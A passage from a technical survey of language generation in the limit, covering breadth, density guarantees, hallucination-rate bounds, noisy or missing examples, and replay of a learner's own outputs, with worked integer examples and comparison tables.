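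The same argument rules out some goals that seem easier. In unambiguous generation, the generator may produce invalid strings and omit valid ones, as long as its output set is closer to K than to any other language in the collection. The distance between two sets is the number of strings in exactly one of them. For example, the set {−5, 3, 4, 5, …} with 10 removed contains one invalid string for L_3 and lacks one valid string, so its distance from L_3 is 2. The set is unambiguous for L_3 because its distance from L_2 and L_4 is 3, and every other language in the threshold collection is further away. No set can be closest to two languages, so unambiguous generation satisfies the uniqueness criterion and is possible exactly when Angluin's condition holds.

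The distance could be replaced by any score that compares a generator with a language, such as the generator's rate of invalid outputs or its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. Kalavasis and colleagues observe that, for any such score, if a generator must eventually score strictly better on K than on every other candidate, the collection must satisfy Angluin's condition.

### The weak condition

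Approximate breadth does not satisfy the uniqueness criterion. For example, in the earlier collection of Z and the sets with one integer missing, the set of all integers except 5 has approximate breadth for Z, because it lacks only one integer, and also for the language that lacks 5. A set can have approximate breadth for two languages only if they differ by finitely many strings. The adversary's strategy therefore still works if the smaller candidates each lack infinitely many strings of the larger language.

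Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator can have approximate breadth in the limit exactly when the collection satisfies the weak Angluin's condition. This condition requires every language L in the collection to have a finite subset T such that any language in the collection that contains T and is a proper subset of L is missing only finitely many strings of L. Angluin's original condition allows no such proper subset.

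The threshold collection fails both conditions because of Z. Any finite set of integers lies inside some threshold set, which lacks infinitely many members of Z. So even a generator that may miss finitely many strings cannot succeed on the whole collection.

The collection containing Z and every set formed by removing one integer from Z fails the original condition but satisfies the weak one. Any two of its languages differ by at most two integers, so T can be empty.

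The regular languages also fail the weak condition, because they include the earlier chain of languages with at most n b's. Any finite set of strings of a's and b's lies inside one of these languages, but each language lacks infinitely many strings of a's and b's. Relaxing exact breadth to approximate breadth therefore does not help even with this simple family.

### Two ways to achieve approximate breadth

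When the weak condition holds, the critical-language algorithm achieves approximate breadth if it outputs all the unseen strings of its chosen language instead of just the first. Eventually K is critical and all of its subset T has appeared among the examples. From then on, the chosen language lies inside K and contains T, so it lacks only finitely many strings of K. If the collection also satisfies Angluin's original condition, the chosen language must be K itself, and the algorithm achieves exact breadth. If neither condition holds, the algorithm still outputs an infinite set of valid strings. The algorithm doesn't need information about which case applies, but it does need a way to test whether one language contains another.

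Another algorithm avoids those tests if the learner can list the set T for each candidate. As in Angluin's identification procedure, it picks the first consistent candidate whose T has appeared in full. Under the weak condition, it settles on a language that contains K and at most finitely many other strings. At step n, it removes from its output the first n strings in a fixed order of all possible strings. These n strings eventually include every invalid one.

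Suppose the collection consists of Z and every set formed by removing one integer from Z, with Z first on the list and T empty. This learner always picks Z, and at step n it leaves out the first n integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, …. If K is every integer except 1000, which is 2001st in this order, every output is valid from step 2001 on. But at that step the learner also leaves out 2,000 members of K, some of which the adversary may already have shown, and it leaves out one more at each later step. Approximate breadth allows this growth because it only requires the number of omissions to be finite at each step.

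### Exhaustive generation

Charikar and Pabbaraju's standard, exhaustive generation, treats such omissions differently. It is based on the "generate-only" mode described earlier, in which the examples stop and the learner continues to produce strings. From some step on, the strings it would produce in this mode must satisfy two requirements:

- At most finitely many of them are invalid.
- Together with the sample and the learner's outputs at earlier steps, they include all of K.

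A learner may therefore leave a string out of its current list if it has already output that string. In the example with one integer missing, the learner could start its list at step n with the nth integer in the order and continue from there. At each step, it would output the first integer on the list. It would then have already output every integer it left out, so the omissions would not count against it.

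Exhaustive generation allows a finite number of invalid strings, while approximate breadth allows none. Exhaustive generation also requires the learner to eventually produce every string of K that the adversary has not shown, which approximate breadth does not require. The two standards are still achievable for exactly the same collections, those that satisfy the weak condition. Charikar and Pabbaraju found this, as did Kalavasis and colleagues independently. Charikar and Pabbaraju had earlier used the threshold collection to give the first impossibility proof that covered every generator, whether or not a computer could check its outputs.

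### Generators that settle on one set

In the example with one integer missing, the learner with approximate breadth changes its output set at every step. Kalavasis and colleagues also study stable generators, whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Gold required an identifier's guess to eventually stop changing too, and practical training also ends with a fixed model. The output set here may include examples already shown, since otherwise removing each new example would count as a change.

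A generator with exact breadth is stable in this sense, because its set is K from some step on. A generator with approximate breadth may keep changing its set, and for some collections it must. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a stable generator can have approximate breadth only if the collection satisfies Angluin's original condition. That condition also makes exact breadth possible, so approximate breadth is no easier for stable generators to achieve.

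For the collection consisting of Z and every set that omits exactly one integer, no stable generator can even guarantee an infinite set of valid strings. The adversary shows the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … until the generator outputs an infinite set. It then picks an unseen integer i from that set and continues through all the other integers in order. If the generator kept its set, the target would be Z without i, and its set would always contain the invalid string i. The generator must therefore switch to another infinite set. When it does, the adversary shows i and does the same with an unseen integer from the new set. If this continues forever, the target is Z, and the generator never stops changing its set.

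For other collections that fail Angluin's condition, the proof for approximate breadth uses a counting argument. Let L be a language without a tell-tale. In each stage, the adversary shows strings from a candidate language strictly contained in L until the generator has approximate breadth for it, then shows a string of L that is not in that candidate. Every later candidate contains that string, so the adversary never uses the same candidate twice. If the stages continue forever, the target is L.

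The generator can end a stage without failing, because its set may have approximate breadth for both L and the smaller candidate. But suppose it settles on a set G that lacks d strings of L. In every later stage, the candidate contains G and lies inside L, so it consists of G and some of the d missing strings. Only 2^d languages fit, but the adversary uses infinitely many candidates, so the generator cannot settle on G.

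Allowing finitely many invalid strings makes stability easier. For the sets with one integer missing, a generator can output Z at every step, which covers all of K and includes at most one invalid integer. For any collection that satisfies the weak condition, the learner that uses the sets T can similarly keep every string in its chosen language.

The following table compares these requirements on the two integer collections.

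| Requirement on the output set | Possible exactly when | Z and the threshold sets | Z and the sets with one integer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | Angluin's condition holds | No | No |
| Approximate breadth | The weak condition holds | No | Yes |
| Approximate breadth, stable | Angluin's condition holds | No | No |
| All of K and at most finitely many invalid strings | The weak condition holds | No | Yes |
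| Infinitely many valid strings, none invalid | The collection is countable (sufficient) | Yes | Yes |
| Infinitely many valid strings, none invalid, stable | The witness condition of Mansouri and colleagues holds | Yes | No |

The threshold collection has a stable generator, which can output every integer above the first example and never change its answer. If K is Z, this set leaves out infinitely many integers. For the other collection, a generator can cover nearly all of K, but only if it keeps changing which strings it leaves out.

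### The argument from calibration

Kalai and Vempala reach a similar-sounding conclusion by a different argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A model is calibrated, roughly, if the strings to which it assigns a given probability occur that often. Kalavasis and colleagues summarise the result as a lower bound on how often a model produces invalid strings, under certain assumptions about the language and the training data. The bound is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a measure of the model's miscalibration and a term of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. If a fifth of the facts appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples must produce invalid strings at least about 20% of the time.

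In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extended this approach by comparing generation with classifying strings as valid or invalid. They showed that a calibrated model's rate of invalid outputs is at least roughly twice the error rate on the classification task.

These results give error rates after a finite amount of training, but they assume that the model is calibrated. A model that always writes the same true sentence never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. The theorems about breadth don't assume this, but they concern only what a generator can achieve in the limit and give no error rates. For example, for any finite collection of languages, some generator eventually achieves exact breadth, but a calibrated model can still produce many invalid strings after a particular number of training examples.

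### Possible outputs and likely outputs

Exact and approximate breadth depend only on which strings a generator can produce, not on how often it produces them. Suppose K is Z, and a generator outputs 0 with probability 0.999999 and divides the remaining probability among all the other integers. It meets both standards because it can produce every integer, but a user would see extreme mode collapse. A generator that can produce a single invalid string fails both standards, even if the probability of producing it is one in a trillion.

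Real language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so they can produce any string unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. Without that exclusion, a model covers all of K but can also produce every invalid string. Excluding unlikely tokens reduces the set of possible outputs, but it may remove valid strings along with invalid ones. The theorems imply that no method of choosing this set can guarantee exact breadth for a collection that fails Angluin's condition.

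The same conditions apply when the training examples are random. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if a collection satisfies the condition for exact or approximate breadth, a generator's probability of failing to achieve that kind of breadth can fall exponentially with the number of examples. If the collection fails the condition, then for every generator there is some distribution on which this probability does not shrink to zero.

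The theorems also do not distinguish large infinite omissions from small ones. A generator that leaves out every millionth integer lacks approximate breadth for Z, just like one that produces only powers of two. Density, used earlier to compare learners with limited memory, measures this difference.

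## How much of the language can a generator cover, with no errors or with a few?

For every countable collection, some generator whose errors eventually stop can cover half of K, measured by density. In the standard game no generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can always get to the other half first. Density is an average over a fixed order, so a generator can cover half of K and still leave long gaps, and for some collections every generator leaves such gaps. Letting a generator err forever, at a rate that shrinks to zero, raises the guarantee for countable collections when the adversary withholds much of K, and also when strings count only if the generator outputs them before a deadline.

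### Upper and lower density

Density is again the limiting share of K's strings, counted in a fixed order, that a generator covers. If the covered share of the first N strings keeps fluctuating as N grows, the lower density is the smallest value it keeps coming close to, and the upper density is the largest. Exact and approximate breadth concern what a generator could produce at a single step, but density here counts everything it outputs over the whole game.

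Kleinberg and Wei give the example of the integers from 3^k to 2·3^k for k = 0, 1, 2, …, which form the set {1, 2, 3, …, 6, 9, …, 18, 27, …, 54, …}. This set contains 370 of the first 486 positive integers, or 76%. It contains nothing from 487 to 728, so its share of the first 728 is only 51%. As k grows, these two percentages approach 75% and 50%, so the upper density is 3/4 and the lower density is 1/2. A guarantee of lower density is stronger because it applies to the first N integers for every large N.

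A set's density depends on the order in which the elements are listed. The even numbers have density 1/2 among the positive integers in their usual order, but density 1 if the list has one even number, then an odd one, then two even numbers, then an odd one, then four even numbers, and so on, doubling each time. Kleinberg and Wei treat the order as a ranking by importance, so a generator that misses only low-ranked strings loses little.

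The critical-language algorithm's output can have density zero. In the earlier run where it output only powers of two, it produced 19 of the first million positive integers.

No generator can guarantee covering more than 1/2 of K, even if it knows K. The adversary can keep showing the earliest string in the order that neither side has used, with rare extra steps to show strings the generator has already produced. It then shows at least about half of the first N strings before the generator can produce them, so they no longer count as new.

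### Widening the output again

One of Kleinberg and Wei's collections contains the set of all positive integers and, for each k, a language L_k containing the integers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100. Suppose K is the set of all positive integers and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, and so on. A generator that always uses the smallest consistent language outputs only multiples of 100, so it covers at most 1% of K.

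The generator can do much better by guessing from the larger language whenever a new example isn't a multiple of 100. It answers each such example with the smallest positive integer that neither side has used, and each multiple of 100 with an unused multiple of 100. Each answer of the first kind is a guess that may be wrong, since nothing in the sample shows that the integer is valid. If K is some L_k, the adversary has only finitely many examples that aren't multiples of 100, so the guesses eventually stop. If K is the set of all positive integers, they never stop, and the generator covers at least 49.5% of K.

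In a more complicated collection, a generator could fall back too far, and if it returned infinitely often to a language larger than K, its errors might never stop. Under Kleinberg and Wei's rule, when an example is outside the language in use, the generator moves back up the chain of critical languages only as far as the smallest one that contains the example. K contains every example, so once K is permanently in the chain and the generator has reached it, the generator never moves back past it. The generator also returns to K infinitely often, because the adversary eventually gives an example outside any smaller language.

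Kleinberg and Wei used this rule to build a generator with upper density as close to 1/2 as desired. They also used it to build another with lower density at least 1/8, which required a much longer proof.

Such a generator may still have to use very sparse languages again and again. Let M_n consist of 0, 3, 9, 27, 81, … and the n integers after each of these. M_1 is {0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 27, 28, …}, which includes only 26 of the first million non-negative integers. Every M_n has density zero, but together they contain every non-negative integer. If K is the set of all non-negative integers, the adversary can show members of M_1 until the generator uses a language inside M_1, then do the same with M_2, and so on. The generator's language therefore keeps returning to density zero. Its outputs can still cover half of K, because the ones it produced while using denser languages still count.

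### A patient generator

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the guaranteed lower density from 1/8 to 1/2, which settles the question for countable collections. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, found a shorter proof, based on a version of the critical-language algorithm that is slower to narrow its output. Their generator follows three rules:

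- It outputs the first unused string of its current language.
- It considers further candidates only after keeping the same language for 2^τ steps. The counter τ starts at 1 and rises by one whenever the language changes.
- When an example contradicts its language, it goes back to the nearest earlier critical language that contains the example, and sets all later candidates aside.

Suppose the collection with the multiples of 100 is listed with the set of all positive integers first, and the adversary begins with 100, 200, 300, …. The generator outputs the smallest unused integers for at least 2 steps before it narrows to L_1. If the adversary then shows 5, the generator returns to the set of all positive integers and stays there for at least 8 steps. After the next such return, it stays for at least 32. Each time the adversary tries to draw the generator into a narrow language, the generator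 has time to output more of the small integers.

To see why this achieves 1/2, consider the first N strings of K once the errors have stopped. Some of them reach the adversary first, and each of these is of one of two types:

- The string belonged to the generator's language at the previous step. The generator chose the first unused string of that language, so its previous output comes earlier in the order. That output can be paired with the adversary's string, and no other string needs the same partner.
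- The string contradicted the generator's language. The generator then went back to a larger language that contains the string. It had earlier spent 2^τ steps on that larger language while the string was still unused, so it had output 2^τ strings that come earlier in the order.

Different contradictions have different values of τ and separate groups of earlier outputs. These groups must all fit among the first N strings, so at most log_2 N contradictions of this type can occur there, or 19 among the first million. Apart from these and a fixed number of early strings, every string the adversary takes has its own partner among the outputs. The generator's share is therefore at least 1/2 in the limit. Li and Zhang also wrote this proof in Lean.

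A generator can cover more than 1/2 of K if it is allowed more than one output per example. With q outputs per example, Cai and colleagues' generator covers q/(q + 1) of K, or 90% when q is nine.

Random choices also help if the adversary fixes its whole order in advance. The generator can then cover 1 − 1/e of K on average, about 63%, and no generator can guarantee more. It divides the strings into large blocks and answers each example with a random unused string from the same block. The adversary cannot react, so some of its examples are strings that the generator has already output. When the adversary has gone through a share s of a block, the share that neither side has used is about (1 − s)(1 + ln(1 − s)). This reaches zero at s = 1 − 1/e, and because the generator makes one output per example, it has by then covered about 63% of the block. If the adversary can see the outputs before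 it chooses its next example, the limit returns to 1/2.

Cai and colleagues also show that, for any finite number of orderings of the strings, a single generator can achieve lower density 1/2 in all of them at once.

### When the adversary shows only part of K

Training data never contains every valid sentence, so in their second paper Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary choose any infinite subset C of K and show only the strings in C. A learner can still generate from every countable collection, even though it may never see the strings that distinguish K from other candidates.

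However, the learner may be unable to do so by choosing one candidate. Let L_n be the set of all positive integers except n, and suppose K is L_7 and the adversary shows only even numbers. Every candidate other than L_7 contains 7, and the examples fit L_9 and L_11 as well as they fit L_7. The learner can instead use the intersection of several candidates, leaving out at step t every integer up to t that has not appeared. From step 7 on, this excludes 7, so all its outputs are valid.

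If the adversary shows only a subset C of the target language K, and C has lower density α in K, Kleinberg and Wei's generator covers at least α/2 of K. For example, if the adversary shows 40% of K, the generator is guaranteed to cover at least 20%. No generator can guarantee more in general, because C might be one of the candidate languages. The generator would then eventually have to stay inside C, in case C was the target, and the adversary could show half of C's strings before the generator output them.

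### Gaps that density does not detect

A set of strings can have density 1 and still have arbitrarily long gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, also by Kleinberg and Wei, gives the example of all positive integers except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. At k = 20 the set lacks 21 consecutive integers just above a million, which hardly affects its share of the integers up to that point. Language models represent texts as points in space and place similar texts close together, so a gap of this kind could correspond to a topic or style that a generator omits.

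Lower Banach density takes these gaps into account. It is the limit, as intervals of K get longer, of the smallest share of any interval of that length that the generator outputs. In the example it is zero. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some countable collections, every generator whose errors eventually stop can be forced to have lower Banach density zero.

Whether a collection allows 1/2 depends on how its languages nest. A tell-tale of a language is a finite subset that no smaller language in the collection contains. Suppose we remove every language that has a tell-tale, then repeat this step, treating the remaining languages as the collection. The Cantor–Bendixson rank of the original collection is the number of rounds needed to remove every language. A collection that satisfies Angluin's condition has rank 1. The threshold collection has rank 2, because the threshold sets are removed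 in the first round and Z in the second. If the rank is finite, a generator can cover half of every sufficiently long interval, up to a vanishing shortfall.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, explain why the generator loses coverage when the rank is infinite. Suppose the candidates include a chain K ⊃ L_1 ⊃ … ⊃ L_r. The adversary first shows strings of L_r, and the generator must eventually stay inside L_r in case L_r is the target. The adversary then shows a string from the next layer, the part of L_{r−1} outside L_r. The generator can safely use that layer only now, after the adversary has already taken one string from it. If an interval contains m strings of a layer, the generator can count on only m/2 of them, rounded down.

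For an interval of 12 strings, this gives the following totals:

| Layers within the interval | Strings the generator can secure |
|---|---|
| 1 layer of 12 | 6 |
| 4 layers of 3 | 4 |
| 6 layers of 2 | 6 |
| 12 layers of 1 | 0 |

A long chain therefore does no harm if each layer has an even number of strings in the interval, but it does severe harm if each has only one. With few layers, the generator loses at most half a string per layer, which is negligible in a long interval. Kleinberg and Wei turn these counts into a formula for the best possible lower Banach density on each target. A single generator achieves the best value on every target, and every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some collection.

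In two or more dimensions, where boxes replace intervals, the adversary can sometimes hold the generator to density zero even if the collection contains a single known language, because no strategy balances all the long, thin boxes. Kleinberg and Wei's earlier paper shows that a generator can achieve density arbitrarily close to 1/2 for collections of finite rank if boxes with very few strings for their volume do not count.

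There may also be no single best generator. The newer paper constructs a collection with a special language K_0 for which one generator guarantees 1/4 on K_0, and another guarantees 1/2 on every other language. But for any single generator that guarantees x on K_0 and y on all the others, x + y is at most 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/4 on K_0 can therefore guarantee at most 1/4 on all the others, and its designer must choose this tradeoff before knowing the target.

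Another way to prevent neglect is to name the groups that matter. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) requires valid outputs that also represent given groups of strings in roughly the proportions found in the examples, within a tolerance α. This can be much harder than producing valid strings. If every candidate language contains all the even numbers but the candidates differ in their odd numbers, a generator can output only even numbers and never err. But if half the examples are odd, it also has to output odd numbers, and there may be no new ones that it can be sure are valid. The paper replaces the closure dimension with a group closure dimension, which depends on the groups and α as well as the collection. This dimension determines when a uniform bound on the number of examples exists.

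### Errors that never stop

All these guarantees require the errors to end. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, ask what a generator gains if they only become rare. They measure the two sides of the trade-off separately:

- Precision is the share of the outputs so far that are valid, in the limit. If the share fluctuates, the smallest value that it keeps approaching counts.
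- Recall is the lower density of the outputs in K.

A generator that outputs an invalid string only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … makes 19 errors in the first million steps. It never stops making errors, but its precision is 1.

The guarantees depend on how much of K the adversary shows and on whether the generator may sometimes repeat strings that have appeared. In the table, α and β are the lower and upper densities of the part the adversary shows, and every entry comes with precision 1.

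| Rules for the generator | Recall if the adversary shows all of K | Recall if it shows part of K |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats, errors stop | 1/2 | α/2 |
| No repeats, errors become rare | 1/2 | the larger of 1 − β and α/3 |
| Some repeats, errors stop | 1 | α |
| Some repeats, errors become rare | 1 | 1 |

When the adversary shows all of K, allowing rare errors does not by itself let the generator cover more of K. The limit of 1/2 arises because the generator must output strings before the adversary shows them, which it would have to do even if it knew K.

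When the adversary withholds strings, the generator can find them by exploring. On rare steps, it goes through all possible strings in order and outputs the next unused one, valid or not. It eventually outputs every string of K that the adversary never shows, and these make up at least 1 − β of K. On the other steps, it follows a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm. The adversary may show two strings between consecutive safe outputs, so this part guarantees only α/3 instead of α/2.

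If the adversary shows 10% of K, so that α and β are both 0.1, exploration raises the guarantee from 5% to 90%. If it shows 80%, exploration lowers the guarantee from 40% to about 27%. When α and β are equal, exploration gives the better guarantee if the adversary shows less than two thirds of K.

Allowing repeats raises recall by letting the generator copy the adversary's examples. If one output in a hundred may be a copy, a generator with no deadline can work through the examples one by one and eventually copy them all. Recall is then 1 if the adversary shows all of K, but much of this coverage may be copying, so it is weak evidence of the generator's ability to find new strings.

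### Deadlines

A string counts towards density even if the generator outputs it too late to be useful. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts the ith string of K only if the generator outputs it by step D(i), where D is a deadline function. Adding deadlines greatly changes how much it helps to allow rare errors.

The sparse languages M_1, M_2, M_3, … show why. Suppose K is the set of all non-negative integers, but the adversary shows only members of M_1 for a very long time. If the generator's errors must stop whenever M_1 is the target, it eventually outputs only members of M_1, which contains just 26 of the first million integers. The patient generator would make up for this after the adversary showed a number outside M_1, but with deadlines, it would be too late for most of the first million integers. The adversary then does the same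 with M_2, M_3 and so on. Ganju and colleagues prove that on such a collection, the adversary can hold every generator whose errors eventually stop to a lower density of zero, however late the deadlines are.

If errors may continue at a rate that shrinks to zero, a randomised generator can achieve lower density 1/2 for any deadline function that grows faster than linearly. It has to keep trying strings outside M_1 that would be errors if M_1 were the target, and the deadlines determine how often. If D(i) = i², the deadlines of the first 1,000 strings have passed by step one million, so the generator must have risked on the order of 1,000 errors, or 0.1% of its outputs. By step t, the required number is on the order of √t, which is a vanishing share of the outputs. But if D(i) = 10i, the number of strings due is always a tenth of the number of steps, so a generator that kept up would need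 an error rate that does not shrink to zero. Ganju and colleagues show that with linear deadlines and a vanishing error rate, the adversary can again force the density to zero.

### Error rates for uncountable collections

For some uncountable collections, generation is possible only if errors are allowed. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines the error rate as the limit superior of the share of steps so far with an invalid output. The adversary cannot repeat examples, a rule that Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold also used when counting errors.

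One of their collections uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth d holds d strings, with the root at depth 1, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. The generator outputs an unseen string from the same node as the latest example. This fails only when the adversary has just shown the node's last unseen string. The first 100 nodes of a path hold 5,050 strings, so the generator makes at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. For 1,000 nodes the rate is at most 0.2%, and it approaches zero as the number of nodes grows.

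An adversary can make any generator err infinitely often on this collection. Each time the adversary finishes a node, it continues the path through a child whose part of the tree doesn't contain the generator's latest output. That output is therefore either an old example or outside K.

Panigrahi and colleagues also construct, for every β above 0 and up to 1, a collection on which β is the lowest achievable error rate. Permitting a higher error rate does not always help. For example, on the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, the adversary that stays ahead of the learner makes every output wrong.

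Allowing more errors does not necessarily increase coverage either. For every such β and every α from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection for which β is the lowest possible error rate, α is the highest lower density possible at any error rate, and one generator achieves both. For one collection, generation with finitely many errors is possible, but every generator has density zero, however many errors it makes. This cannot happen with a countable collection, for which a density of 1/2 is always achievable.

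A generator can also have a low error rate per step when almost all the distinct strings it produces are invalid. In this version of the game, it may repeat an output that the adversary has not yet shown, so it could output the same valid string 99 times for every new invalid one and have an error rate of only 1%. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove the results about achievable rates and densities again for generators that never repeat an output, for which the share of wrong steps equals the share of invalid strings.

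## What happens when the examples contain errors or the learner's own outputs?

A learner can still generate from every countable collection if some examples are invalid, provided that their share shrinks to zero. This remains true if examples are missing or if an adversary shows the learner its own earlier outputs as if they were examples. Flawed data do more harm when the learner must meet a stronger guarantee, such as coverage of K. For some uncountable collections, one bad example can make generation impossible.

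### A few invalid examples

Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, let the adversary insert finitely many strings from outside K, without telling the learner how many or which ones. The usual algorithms fail in this setting because they permanently discard any candidate language that doesn't contain every example, and the inserted strings make them discard K itself.

Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, give a case where K is the set of positive integers and comes first on the list. The other candidates are L_1, L_2, L_3, …, where L_i consists of −1, −2, the positive integers below i, and every integer at or below −100. The adversary shows −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, …. The first example, −2, eliminates K. At every later step t, only one of the first t candidates is consistent, and all its unseen members are −100 or lower.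 The learner therefore outputs integers outside K forever.

Mehrotra and colleagues fix this by adding to the list every language that can be made from a candidate by inserting finitely many strings and removing finitely many others. The list is still countable, and it now includes the exact set of strings the adversary shows, which here is the positive integers plus −1 and −2. The critical-language algorithm eventually outputs only unseen members of this set. Once all the invalid strings have appeared, every unseen member of the set belongs to K. Membership queries are enough, because the algorithm can answer a query about a modified candidate by querying the original and checking the finite sets of inserted and removed strings.

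Raman and Raman had already proved that countable collections can still be generated in the limit when the examples contain finitely many errors. One way to prove this is to have the learner ignore the first half of the examples it has seen at each step. The second half eventually contains no errors, so the learner can apply an algorithm that does not need to see all of K.

### What one bad example can cost

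A single error can remove a uniform bound on the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the strings are arranged in infinitely many infinite rows, and L_i contains every row except row i. With perfect data, a learner can avoid errors by outputting another string from the same row as any example. But if one example may be invalid, an adversary can show one string from each of rows 1 to 1,000. Any string the learner then outputs comes from some row j, and the target could still be L_j, which lacks at most one of the examples. The same argument works for any number of rows, so no uniform bound exists.

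Each language still has its own bound. If two examples come from the same row, at least one is valid, so the learner can safely use that row. If no row has two examples, the learner uses the highest-numbered row it has seen, which is beyond row i after i + 1 different examples. With up to five invalid examples, the learner would look for six from the same row, and 5i + 1 examples would be enough.

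Raman and Raman prove that, despite errors, every finite collection still has a uniform bound and every countable collection still has a bound for each language, although the bounds may depend on the number of errors. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* adds that only the first error affects whether such bounds exist. A collection that has a uniform bound when one example may be invalid also has one when a million may be, though it may be larger, and the same is true of separate bounds for each language. However, some uncountable collections have a uniform bound with perfect data but not even separate bounds when one example may be invalid.

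For generation in the limit, each further error can matter. Bai and colleagues show this by combining two kinds of language:

- languages that contain 0 and all but finitely many positive integers, along with any other integers
- languages that contain every negative integer and any set of positive ones, but not 0

With perfect data, the learner can use 0 as a label, outputting ever larger positive integers if 0 has appeared and negative integers if it hasn't. If one example may be invalid, the adversary can show 0 at the start whatever the target is, so seeing 0 gives the learner no information about the target. Without the label, the collection includes the union that, as explained earlier, no learner can generate from. If all the integers from 0 to i are used as labels, a learner can generate from the resulting collection with i invalid examples but not with i + 1.

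The learner may also need to know the maximum number of errors. Another of Bai and colleagues' collections contains the threshold sets that start at 0 or above and every language made up of all the negative integers and some set of non-negative ones. If at most five examples can be invalid, the learner can output positive integers until −1 to −6 have all appeared, then switch to negative ones. If the number of errors is finite but unknown, the negative integers seen so far might all be errors, however many there are. The adversary can then defeat every learner by alternating between positive and negative integers, as it did with the union.

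### Missing examples

Every countable collection has a learner whose bound on the number of examples it needs does not depend on their order. Such a learner still succeeds if the adversary never shows all of K because, as Bai and colleagues point out, any finite sequence of different strings from K could be the beginning of a complete enumeration.

No such learner exists for the collection that uses 0 as a label. If the adversary never shows 0, the learner cannot determine which kind of language the target is, so this single omission makes generation impossible.

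In the most extreme case, the adversary shows the learner no examples. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner can still generate from a countable collection exactly when every finite group of its languages has infinitely many strings in common. At step t, the learner outputs a new string that belongs to each of the first t languages. The threshold collection meets this condition, and the outputs 0, 1, 2, … are eventually valid for every language in it. A collection fails the condition if the even numbers are one of its languages and the odd numbers are another, because those two languages have no strings in common.

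### Errors that never stop

Collecting more text from the web keeps bringing in more errors, so Mehrotra and colleagues allow infinitely many invalid examples and measure their share of the first n examples. They prove that a learner can generate from every countable collection of languages if this share approaches zero, as it does when the adversary shows invalid strings only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This holds even if the adversary also omits infinitely many of the language's strings.

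Enlarging the list no longer works, because allowing infinitely many changes to each candidate would make it uncountable. The learner also can't discard a candidate for having too high an error rate, since the rate for K may be high at first and the rate for a wrong candidate may keep rising and falling. Instead, the learner penalises candidates:

1. It gives L_i a score that starts at i. The score rises by one at each step where L_i lacks more than a certain share of the examples. This share could be 1/4 for L_1, 1/8 for L_2, 1/16 for L_3 and so on, which adds up to 1/2.
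2. It goes through the first t candidates from the lowest score up and intersects them for as long as the result is infinite.
3. It outputs an unseen string from the intersection.

K's error rate approaches zero, so its score eventually stops rising at some value p. Only finitely many candidates have scores that stay at or below p, and eventually at least half of the examples belong to all of them. If the adversary never repeats an example, the intersection of these candidates is infinite. The learner eventually includes all of them, including K, before any other candidate, so its outputs are valid.

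Generation can fail if the share of errors in the examples need not approach zero, however small that share is. Suppose that up to 1% of the examples may be invalid. Divide the positive integers into 101 classes by their remainder on division by 101, and let each of 101 languages lack a different class. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, …, each language lacks about 0.99% of the examples, so any of them could be the target. The learner must choose outputs from at least one class infinitely often, so it produces infinitely many invalid outputs if the target is the language that lacks that class.

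Mehrotra and colleagues show that a learner can still generate from a collection of at most 1/c languages when the share of errors is at most c. With 50 languages and 1% errors, for instance, each candidate that fits the data lacks at most 1% of the examples. At least half of the examples therefore belong to every such candidate, so the candidates have infinitely many strings in common.

### The effect on coverage

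Finitely many errors and omissions do not reduce the density that a generator can guarantee across all countable collections, so it can still cover half of K. This again follows from the enlarged list, because a finite change to K does not affect its density.

Infinitely many errors can reduce the density to zero, even if they become ever rarer. Suppose the collection contains only two languages, the set of all positive integers and the set of squares. The adversary shows the squares in order, except that at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … it shows the next number that is not a square. If K is the set of squares, these exceptions are errors, and their share of the data approaches zero. If K is the set of all positive integers, the data contain no errors. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must eventually output only squares, which make up 1,000 of the first million positive integers.

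The adversary succeeds here by showing large numbers too early. Mehrotra and colleagues also study an adversary who, from some step on, must choose the nth example from the first Mn strings of K unless that example is an error. The squares break this rule if K is the set of all positive integers, because the nth example is close to n². Under the rule, a generator can achieve lower density arbitrarily close to 1/(2M) on every countable collection, even with omissions and a vanishing share of errors. For some collections, no generator can exceed 1/M. Mehrotra and colleagues compare the rule to curriculum learning, which trains a model on easy examples before hard ones.

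### When outputs return as examples

Text written by language models now appears on the web and can enter the training data of later models. This can make those models worse, which researchers call model collapse. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) model this reuse with what they call replay, where the adversary can show the learner any of its own earlier outputs as examples, including invalid ones. The table shows whether every collection that allows a guarantee with perfect data still allows it under replay.

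| Guarantee | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-uniform generation | Yes | No | No |
| Generation in the limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generation in the limit by naming a candidate | No | No | No |

Uniform generation is still possible with replay because the learner knows how many different examples it needs. Until it has seen that many, it outputs only its first example, which must be valid because the learner had not yet output anything that could be replayed. Replay therefore cannot introduce an error, and the number of examples needed stays the same.

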